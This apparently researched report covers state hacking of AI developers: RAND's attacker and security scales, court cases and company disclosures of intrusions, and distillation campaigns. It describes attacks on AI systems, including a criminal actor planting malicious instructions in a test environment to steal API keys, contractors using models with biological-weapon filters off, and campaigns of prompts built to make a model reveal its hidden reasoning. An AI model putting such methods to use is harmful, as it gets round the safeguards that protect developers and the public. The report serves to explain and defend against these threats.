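# State Hacking of AI Developers and the Danger That AI-Enabled Hacking Unlocks Dangerous AI

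## What states could take from an AI developer, and how attackers and defences are graded

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building one takes specialised chips and scarce expertise, and few organisations can afford both. Hacking costs far less, and several governments employ people who can break into well-defended companies. A state that cannot build a frontier model might therefore be able to get one, or its abilities, by hacking a company that has built one.

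Developers use training, filters and account checks to stop the models in their public services from helping with serious harm. They can also monitor what customers ask and close accounts that look dangerous. A state running a stolen copy on its own machines would face no filters, account checks or monitoring, and could try to remove the refusals the developer had trained into the model.

### What a developer holds

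Most of the models at issue are large language models. Each has an architecture, which is a fixed mathematical structure, and weights, which are a very large set of numbers within that structure. The weights start out random. During training, computers feed the model huge amounts of text, have it predict the next fragment of each passage, and adjust the weights slightly after each error. In post-training, the developer uses human ratings and other methods to make the model useful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means loading them onto chips and calculating an answer to each question.

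Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. The prices are old, but the gap explains why the weights matter so much to a thief. Whoever copies them avoids the cost of training and needs only the model's architecture, which a skilled attacker might infer from the weights, and enough compute (chips and computing time) to run it.

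The weights are large computer files that already ran to terabytes in 2024. They are seldom kept in one place. RAND lists five settings in which a developer may have to protect them: the training cluster, the research environment, the company's internal use, the public service and, in some cases, the premises of a customer who runs the model separately.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model well, including methods, code and records of failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, sorts this knowledge by whether it helps with training, post-training or running the model. Some of it fills tens of thousands of lines of code, while some fits into a few sentences. Experts at the team's workshop thought that an idea as important as the core of the transformer, the architecture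 behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The study cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use such knowledge.

Training data is less exclusive, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Compute is more exclusive, but it consists of physical hardware, which hackers can't remove remotely. They could at most run their own work on a developer's chips until somebody noticed.

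Two other assets get less attention. The first is access to unreleased models, which a developer tests and uses internally, sometimes before it has finished adding safeguards. An intruder with an employee's account could query such a model without copying anything, but would lose access when the company closed the account. The second is the developer's unpublished findings from its models. These might include zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Until the software's makers repair the flaws, the developer's list of them would be useful to any hacker, with or without AI.

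How a defender might detect a theft depends partly on the size of what is stolen. Terabytes of weights leaving a network cause a noticeable rise in outgoing traffic, but a list of flaws or a description of a training method is small enough to send in an email and would not.

### Grades of attacker and levels of defence

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and built two matching scales, one for attackers and one for defences. The attacker scale grades operational capacity from OC1 to OC5. Each grade compares an operation to what a team of a given size could do with a given amount of time and money.

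| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; insiders |
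| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The grades describe operations, and one state may run operations at several grades. RAND estimates that the top hacking nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so an AI developer could face one even if it is far from the top of a foreign government's list of targets. An operation's budget also understates the resources behind it, because the government has usually already paid for its tools and its access to communications networks and can reuse them at little extra cost.

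OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse legitimate access. An insider may have little or no hacking skill, and RAND groups the two only because defending against either costs about the same.

All these figures assume human labour. In AI-enabled hacking, an AI model does a substantial part of the work of breaking in. If that lets ten people do what used to take a hundred, an operation with OC3 staffing could perform at OC4. Uplift is the usual term for how much more an actor can do with AI than without it.

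The second scale grades defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the protections of those below it and should withstand the attacker grade of the same number. The assurance is weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added a separate set of levels for algorithmic secrets, because a company might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. A single number for the whole company can hide that difference.

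The catalogue between the two scales lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, grouped into nine families. Four families are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, stealing credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the files. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on a stronger model's answers so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. The other four are eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks, physical entry, corrupted suppliers, and the recruitment of people through bribes, extortion or planted job candidates.

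RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 routes likely infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. Strong defences on one route also don't make up for weak defences on another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes for stealing algorithmic secrets, including conversations in which an outsider coaxes information from an employee. Their experts worried most about the routes that rely on people.

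The upper levels differ partly in how tightly they limit outgoing data. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying hard. In one version, researchers may run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 300 years. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy could be ten times smaller, which would still take almost 30 years.

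Software enforces the limit at SL3, which is a weakness because OC4 attackers probably have software zero-days. SL4 therefore enforces the limit in hardware, such as cables that cannot carry more than a set amount of data, and applies it to every connection between the protected machines and the outside world. The suggested limit is about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL5, the weights sit either on a network with no outside connection or inside specialised tamperproof hardware that can return the model's answers but cannot release the weights. On the isolated network, several people must approve anything that leaves, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. For a one-terabyte model, that is more data than SL4 allows, so the extra protection must come from the isolation and the human review.

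The number of independent layers rises as well, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should hold even if all the others fail.

The lower levels of these scales are based on wide agreement and long practice, but experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued over limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities with one-way data links, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software. Security reviews placed Anthropic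 and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

### The states in question

Western governments most often name China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as hacking threats. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes hacking by all four in its March 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* and discusses competition in AI in a separate chapter. The table lists hacking ability and AI ability separately because a country can have one without the other.

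| State | Hacking skill | Ability to build AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | The most active and persistent threat to US government, company and infrastructure networks | The most capable competitor of the United States; aims to lead the world by 2030 |
| Russia | A persistent and advanced threat, in both espionage and destructive attack | Not named in the AI chapter |
| North Korea | Sophisticated and agile; combines hacking with workers hired under false identities | Not named in the AI chapter |
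| Iran | Capable of espionage and attack, with past successes against poorly defended targets | Not named in the AI chapter |

Other official judgements of China and Russia agree. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called China "highly sophisticated and capable" and Russia "capable and irresponsible" in its 2025 annual review, The Independent reported. New Zealand's cyber agency considers China the most persistent and capable state actor in its own networks, according to *China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). These judgements come from governments that regard China and Russia as adversaries, and Beijing rejects them.

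China fits the question least well because it hacks at the highest level but also builds strong models of its own, many of them open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say the open-weight approach is narrowing the American lead. Theft would save China time and money, but it could give a state that has skilled hackers and lacks the chips, staff or know-how to build frontier models something it could not otherwise obtain.

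Russia, North Korea and Iran are the obvious candidates for that description, though the official evidence that they are weak in AI is indirect. The chapter about rivals for world leadership doesn't mention them, which is consistent with their being far behind but doesn't show how far. The chapter does describe one obstacle they share: only a few regions develop and make the advanced chips that the largest models depend on.

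The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that North Korea's hackers already spy to fill gaps in the country's weapons programmes, an example from another field of a state stealing what it cannot develop. Cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring the country at least $1 billion a year. North Korea also increasingly uses workers hired under false identities, which threatens even targets with stronger technical defences. AI companies that recruit remotely are exposed to this threat.

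Iran looks weaker, as it struggled both to defend against Israeli cyber attacks and to respond to them during the twelve-day war in 2025. Judging by these descriptions, China and Russia are the most likely of the four countries to manage OC5 operations and Iran the least likely, though RAND's definitions don't assign countries to grades.

The United States and its allies also have strong offensive services, so a Chinese developer has much the same problem as a Californian one. The Israeli attacks on Iran are one example, and RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A company may also have to defend against its own government. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

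### Why the public evidence is thin

Stealing data leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. According to RAND, most of the skilled, persistent groups that work for states stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts its researchers consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A tally of known cases will therefore undercount the most capable attackers more than it undercounts criminals. A state could also run a stolen model in secret.

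Governments that detect an intrusion often keep the details secret to protect their sources, and tend to publish totals instead. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about 75 per cent had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. New Zealand suspected state links in 86 of 369 potentially significant incidents. Figures like these show that state hacking is common, but not whether an AI developer was among the targets.

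Commercial motives distort the public record in both directions. A developer that discovers a theft may keep quiet for fear of losing customers and investors. But a developer that wants its government to restrain foreign competitors gains from publicising their copying, and security firms have an incentive to report intrusions because they sell protection against them. So if no state theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, that is only weak evidence that none has happened, though the secrecy isn't evidence of a theft either.

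The public evidence is of several kinds, some stronger than others. Court cases are the strongest because defendants can contest the facts, but prosecutors mostly reach people they can arrest, who rarely include hackers working for a foreign government. Companies also disclose intrusions, campaigns to copy their models through public interfaces, and attempts by state hackers to use those models in their operations, but these accounts draw on internal logs that outsiders can seldom check. Researchers can repeat tests of how well AI models hack, although a test network is usually easier to break into than a company with an alert security team. Assessments of a developer's actual defences are more directly relevant, but they depend on how much the developer lets the assessors see. Threat models such as RAND's are estimates, based on known techniques, of what an attacker of a given size could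 do, and they provide little evidence of how often anyone has tried.

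## Court cases, company disclosures and reported intrusions at AI companies

Since 2022, hackers, employees and contractors have obtained confidential files from several AI companies or used the companies' restricted models without authorisation. Others have tried and failed. Only one of the main public cases has gone through a full trial. Public information about the rest comes from charges not yet tried, company disclosures, or newspaper accounts of what officials believe.

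The table lists a state link as alleged where prosecutors or officials have pointed to a government without proving it in court.

| When | Target | What the person or group obtained | Source of the public account | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Trial, with a verdict in January 2026 | A jury found intent to benefit China |
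| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details from staff discussions on an internal forum | Press report citing unnamed insiders | None known |
| 2024 | OpenAI staff | Nothing from work accounts, according to OpenAI | Reports by OpenAI and a security firm | Suspected (China) |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | Possibly recordings and confidential files | Criminal complaint and bail filings | Alleged (Saudi Arabia), but not charged |
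| Reported in 2026 | Nvidia | Nothing publicly identified | Press reports of intelligence findings | Alleged (China), and denied |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | Several weeks' use of models outside assigned work | Company disclosure | None alleged |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | About thirty AI companies | Access keys from at least one company, but not the unreleased model sought | Company disclosure | None alleged; a criminal group |

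### The Google chip files

Linwei Ding was a Google engineer who wrote software for the data centres where the company trains and runs its models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. The charges did not concern model weights.

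While still employed by Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. Google began questioning him in December 2023, more than half a year after he had done most of the copying, and he resigned that month.

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage in February 2025. For economic espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Their evidence included his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China bring its computing infrastructure up to international standards. They also showed that he planned to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.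 The defence argued that Google couldn't call the documents secret because it had left them open to thousands of employees. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven for each offence.

This is the best-established state link in the public record, but it is narrow. The jury had to decide whom Ding meant to benefit, not whether any Chinese official had recruited or instructed him.

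Ding also did not hack anything, since his job gave him access to the files. RAND rates insiders at OC3, well below the most capable states, yet Ding copied files for about a year. The files would mainly help someone who can already make or buy advanced chips in large numbers, which describes China better than North Korea or Iran.

### Two attempts on OpenAI from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times first reported the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

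OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not published its evidence for that belief, so the absence of a state link is the company's own judgement.

After the breach, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, denied that his security concerns were the reason, and disputed his description of its defences. The forum held no model weights, but the intruder's access still mattered because a valuable training idea can be described in a few sentences.

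The 2024 attempt was a phishing campaign, which the security firm Proofpoint described in May as targeting fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation that it did not name. In October OpenAI said that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had sent phishing emails to its employees' personal and work addresses. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file that would have installed spying software. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails before they reached any work inbox.

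The group is suspected of being based in China, but neither company published evidence that the Chinese government directs it. The attack was also simple by the standards of a leading intelligence service. It depended on somebody opening an attachment, and the spyware was a variant of a tool whose code had circulated for years.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi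 engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

The evidence that he planted the device is fairly detailed. Cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. He also left a bag in another room with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside. OpenAI says it has evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). No jury has heard these allegations.

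The evidence that he worked for a government is weaker. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, an offence that doesn't require foreign involvement. A week after the arrest, the government had not said whether he acted alone or for another country, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

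Most of what the public knows about a possible Saudi role comes from the argument over bail. Prosecutors said that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for the flight on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country the day after his arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026). They wrote that Alfozan appeared to have "considerable support from a foreign government". They also alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

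Alfozan's lawyers said he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the devices were allegedly planted, and that the couple meant to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to have his citizenship interview. Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October, after asking whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he fled and lost his bond.

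On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributed the decision to insufficient evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over.

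A bail ruling doesn't determine guilt, and an official's payment for a flight could reflect family connections as easily as a debt to a spy. American prosecutors can charge people with secretly working for a foreign government. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. By late November 2026 prosecutors had not brought that charge against Alfozan.

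What he obtained, if anything, is also uncertain. In October OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention recorded conversations or internal documents. In November prosecutors said he had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. A microphone in an executive meeting room could record people discussing a training method or a release plan, but it could not capture weights.

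### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia supplies the chips that most frontier AI models run on. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had formed a close relationship with a businesswoman, Alice Huang (no relation), and that American intelligence agencies had determined she was passing information to Beijing. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) sets out the sequence of reports. China's main intelligence agency had reportedly recruited her (Moon, 2026, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*).

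ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid alleged affair with suspected spy* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November, days after the company opened an investigation. His resignation isn't an admission that he gave away secrets. According to the article, fresh reports of an affair with an executive who reported directly to him had increased the pressure on him to leave.

Nobody has publicly identified any Nvidia secret that reached China. At the start of its review, before the evidence was in, Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" its secrets or national security had suffered. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations unsubstantiated. Singapore's authorities had questioned Alice Huang in 2025 in an inquiry into her former employer, Megaspeed, and found too little evidence of a crime. They suspected that she had played down her role at the company, and barred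 her from returning. The alleged link to Chinese intelligence therefore depends on findings that the public can't examine.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that advertises its partnership with Nvidia, was accused in 2025 of illegally shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Holt (2026) reports in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* that the Department of Justice has since charged an executive who worked with Megaspeed over the alleged diversion of chips. Holt adds that Alice Huang was reportedly not the only Megaspeed executive in touch with Chinese intelligence. If prosecutors prove the diversion, it will be evidence about access to compute, not about stolen model secrets.

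### Job applicants under false identities

A state can also try to place its own people inside a company. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join (filing quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*).

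Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, but this sentence also describes something that has already happened. It includes no number or country name, and it is unclear whether any of these applicants got a job.

North Korea is an obvious suspect for placing workers inside AI developers because it already does so at other companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security firm, found North Korean operators using invented people with AI-enhanced profiles, along with American front companies, to get remote access to technology firms. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice described schemes that had placed North Korean workers in more than 100 American companies. In one of them, someone abroad used a company laptop to reach export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence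 contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. That contractor doesn't build frontier models, and most of these schemes seem designed to earn wages. But a worker placed to earn wages would still have an employee's access, which North Korea's spies could ask to use.

Pressure on existing staff is harder to document. Constantin lists a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, among the cases that have drawn attention to spying in Silicon Valley. AI developers have responded partly by hiring people from the intelligence services.

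### Attempts to use restricted models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal actor, which the company labels GTG-50020, that set out to use a model without taking a copy of it. The actor had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from the victim or from buyers.

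GTG-50020 then targeted a company that sells AI services. It planted malicious instructions in the company's automated test environment, which exposed the credentials stored there. These included API keys for several AI providers. An API key is a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model. The actor used the stolen keys to run its further attacks, so the model usage was billed to the victim and looked like the victim's own.

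The actor used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days. It had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes against each company. Its stated goal was a pre-release Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to reach one, all of which failed. According to Anthropic, the keys belonged to customers who had stored them on their own systems, and the actor never broke into Anthropic's systems. The figure of thirty also comes from Anthropic, and it counts targets, not successful break-ins.

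No one has linked GTG-50020 to a state, and its record of extortion fits a criminal explanation. The case matters here because of its speed. A criminal with ordinary ambitions used AI to attack much of an industry in less than a week, and a state service could do the same with better tools and more patience. Anthropic also warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Investigators could mistake criminals for state hackers, who can now also pass for criminals without hiding as much of their skill.

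The actor's route was sensible because third parties may hold working keys to a model but have weaker security than its developer. Anthropic has seen several groups look for restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and programmes that give trusted customers special access.

Some data-labelling contractors, who work inside the AI supply chain rating or writing answers for developers to use in post-training, got further than GTG-50020 did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic models that their work did not involve, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological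 weapons.

Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. It has not alleged that any government was involved. The fast response is reassuring, but the company's own monitoring had not flagged the access in the weeks before the tip.

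The contractors could reach less restricted models without the flaw. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms with the biological-weapons filters off. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that a dangerous person could probably have been hired, for example to test models by attacking them. A state that wanted unfiltered answers could have had someone apply for this work instead of hacking the company.

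Anthropic later had a model search the roughly 133 million exchanges from that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that nobody used the gap to work on a biological weapon. It is weaker evidence about other abuse, since the search covered only biology. Anthropic also said that finding the gap made it more likely that similar unknown problems existed.

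### What CrowdStrike's 58 per cent counts

In June 2026 CrowdStrike reported that China-linked hackers accounted for more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). This widely reported figure suggests a much larger campaign than the few cases above do.

That count covers only intrusions at technology companies that CrowdStrike learned of and believed were targeted state operations. Only a handful of companies in the technology sector build frontier models. CrowdStrike listed the hackers' motives as interest in technology development, intellectual property, AI capabilities and access to the victims' customers. Hackers who break into a software supplier to reach its customers may have no interest in AI.

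The figure is also a share, so it doesn't show how many intrusions there were. It would be the same for 58 cases out of 100 as for 580 out of 1,000, and it could rise because Chinese groups did more or because Russian groups did less. It doesn't measure theft either, since an intruder may take nothing of value.

Some coverage turned this into a claim about AI theft. The Washington Times opened by saying Chinese hackers were stepping up attacks to steal advanced AI technology, and described the 58 per cent as especially concerned with AI assets. CrowdStrike, which sells protection to the companies it was describing, encouraged that reading. Its statement said that China-linked groups were spying on technology organisations "to steal the AI capabilities and intellectual property they cannot build fast enough", and a senior executive, Adam Meyers, called AI capabilities the prize. eWeek was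 more careful, reporting only that the activity appeared to have such motives.

In the same report, CrowdStrike says a group it calls Murky Panda tried common passwords against many accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American. That figure covers many sectors and counts the organisations the group targeted, whether or not it got in.

The report does support the more modest conclusion that state hackers may threaten AI developers. CrowdStrike named five China-linked groups that targeted the technology industry, which includes AI developers, more than any other. It also blamed a North Korean group for compromising Axios, a software component that programmers download about 100 million times a week. A compromised component like that could expose a developer that the hackers never chose as a target.

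### The missing case of stolen frontier weights

No state obtained the weights of a frontier model in any of these cases, and no court, government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft. Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

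Neither model matched the strongest of its day, but both cases show that weights can leak through people who received them legitimately. The public found out because the leakers posted the files, which a spy service would be unlikely to do.

The lack of a publicly known case is stronger evidence against a secret theft if such thefts usually become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. If nine in ten such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of a known case should lower that estimate to about 1 per cent. If only one in five would have, the estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent. Most well-resourced state attacks seem to stay secret, so the smaller adjustment is probably closer to the truth.

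The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against a theft followed by open use than against one followed by secret use. If a government had stolen a leading American model and sold copies, or let thousands of people use it, somebody would probably have recognised it. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice a small team running one copy in a secure building.

OpenAI's denial in October 2026 concerned only one employee, and Anthropic's concerned only one group of contractors, so neither establishes that nobody has ever taken the company's weights. Such denials also depend on what the company recorded at the time, and a sufficiently skilled intruder may have altered the records or avoided appearing in them.

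Even the thefts that companies detect can take a long time to become public. Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, and the indictment came 22 months later. OpenAI's forum breach stayed private for more than a year after the company told its staff. Anthropic learned about its contractors in April 2026 and disclosed this in August. By contrast, the arrest over OpenAI's recording device became public within two weeks of the discovery. A developer could therefore know of a theft from 2025 or 2026 that it has not yet disclosed.

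## Copying models through their public interfaces

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking any files, by training a weaker model on its answers, which is called distillation. AI developers have published detailed accusations of distillation by Chinese AI companies, rather than by hacking units. But some of these companies release open-weight models, so copied abilities can also reach governments that couldn't copy a model themselves.

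### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A copier starts with a student that has already learned language and general knowledge, and collects prompts, meaning questions or tasks. The copier sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, throws out the poor ones and trains the student on the rest. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that these collections have typically held around a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

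The student is trained to predict the next token, like any language model. It takes the question and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigned the teacher's actual token a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50 per cent and about 4.6 for 1 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty over all the answers, which makes it more likely to write what the teacher would have written, on these questions and similar ones.

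In the original version of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which conveys more per token than the text alone. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that an outsider can't do this with a commercial model. The public interface doesn't expose all of those probabilities, so the copier has to work from the text.

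Frontier models often write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and copiers particularly want these reasoning transcripts. A student model learns little about solving hard mathematics problems from an answer that may be a single number. The transcript may run to thousands of tokens and include the choice of method, the failed attempts and the checks. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without this reasoning. Several developers therefore hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal the hidden text, according to IT Brief's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

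Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, with smaller "student" models trained on its output. A student with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) scored 94.3 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3 per cent. On graduate-level science questions it scored 62.1 per cent, against R1's 71.5. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science, where guessing among the four options would give 25. The students picked up mathematical method much better than broad knowledge. This kind of training can work with about 4 billion tokens, a small amount by the standards of model training.

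Imitating another model's answers is seldom the last stage of training. The next is usually reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student must generate these attempts itself, so the copier needs chips to run it, as well as its own problems and checking programs. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copied answers mainly help to get this stage started. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models.

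Someone who copies a model through its public interface gets only what appears in the answers they collect, while someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities no customer has tried. A copier can also reach only the models a developer offers to customers, and needs a capable base model and enough compute to train it, but does not have to break into the developer's network. IT Brief reports that Google regards distillation as theft of intellectual property through legitimate access routes. As of February 2026, Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the skilled, persistent groups that usually work for states.

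### The joint advisory of September 2026

American accusations that Chinese developers were copying models broadened during 2026. In February OpenAI warned members of Congress that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that month. On 23 April the White House's science office issued a memorandum describing deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China.

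On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

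The companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the advisory. A government may know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, paid for it or received the results, and the agencies judged even awareness to be only likely. They didn't publish the evidence for that judgement.

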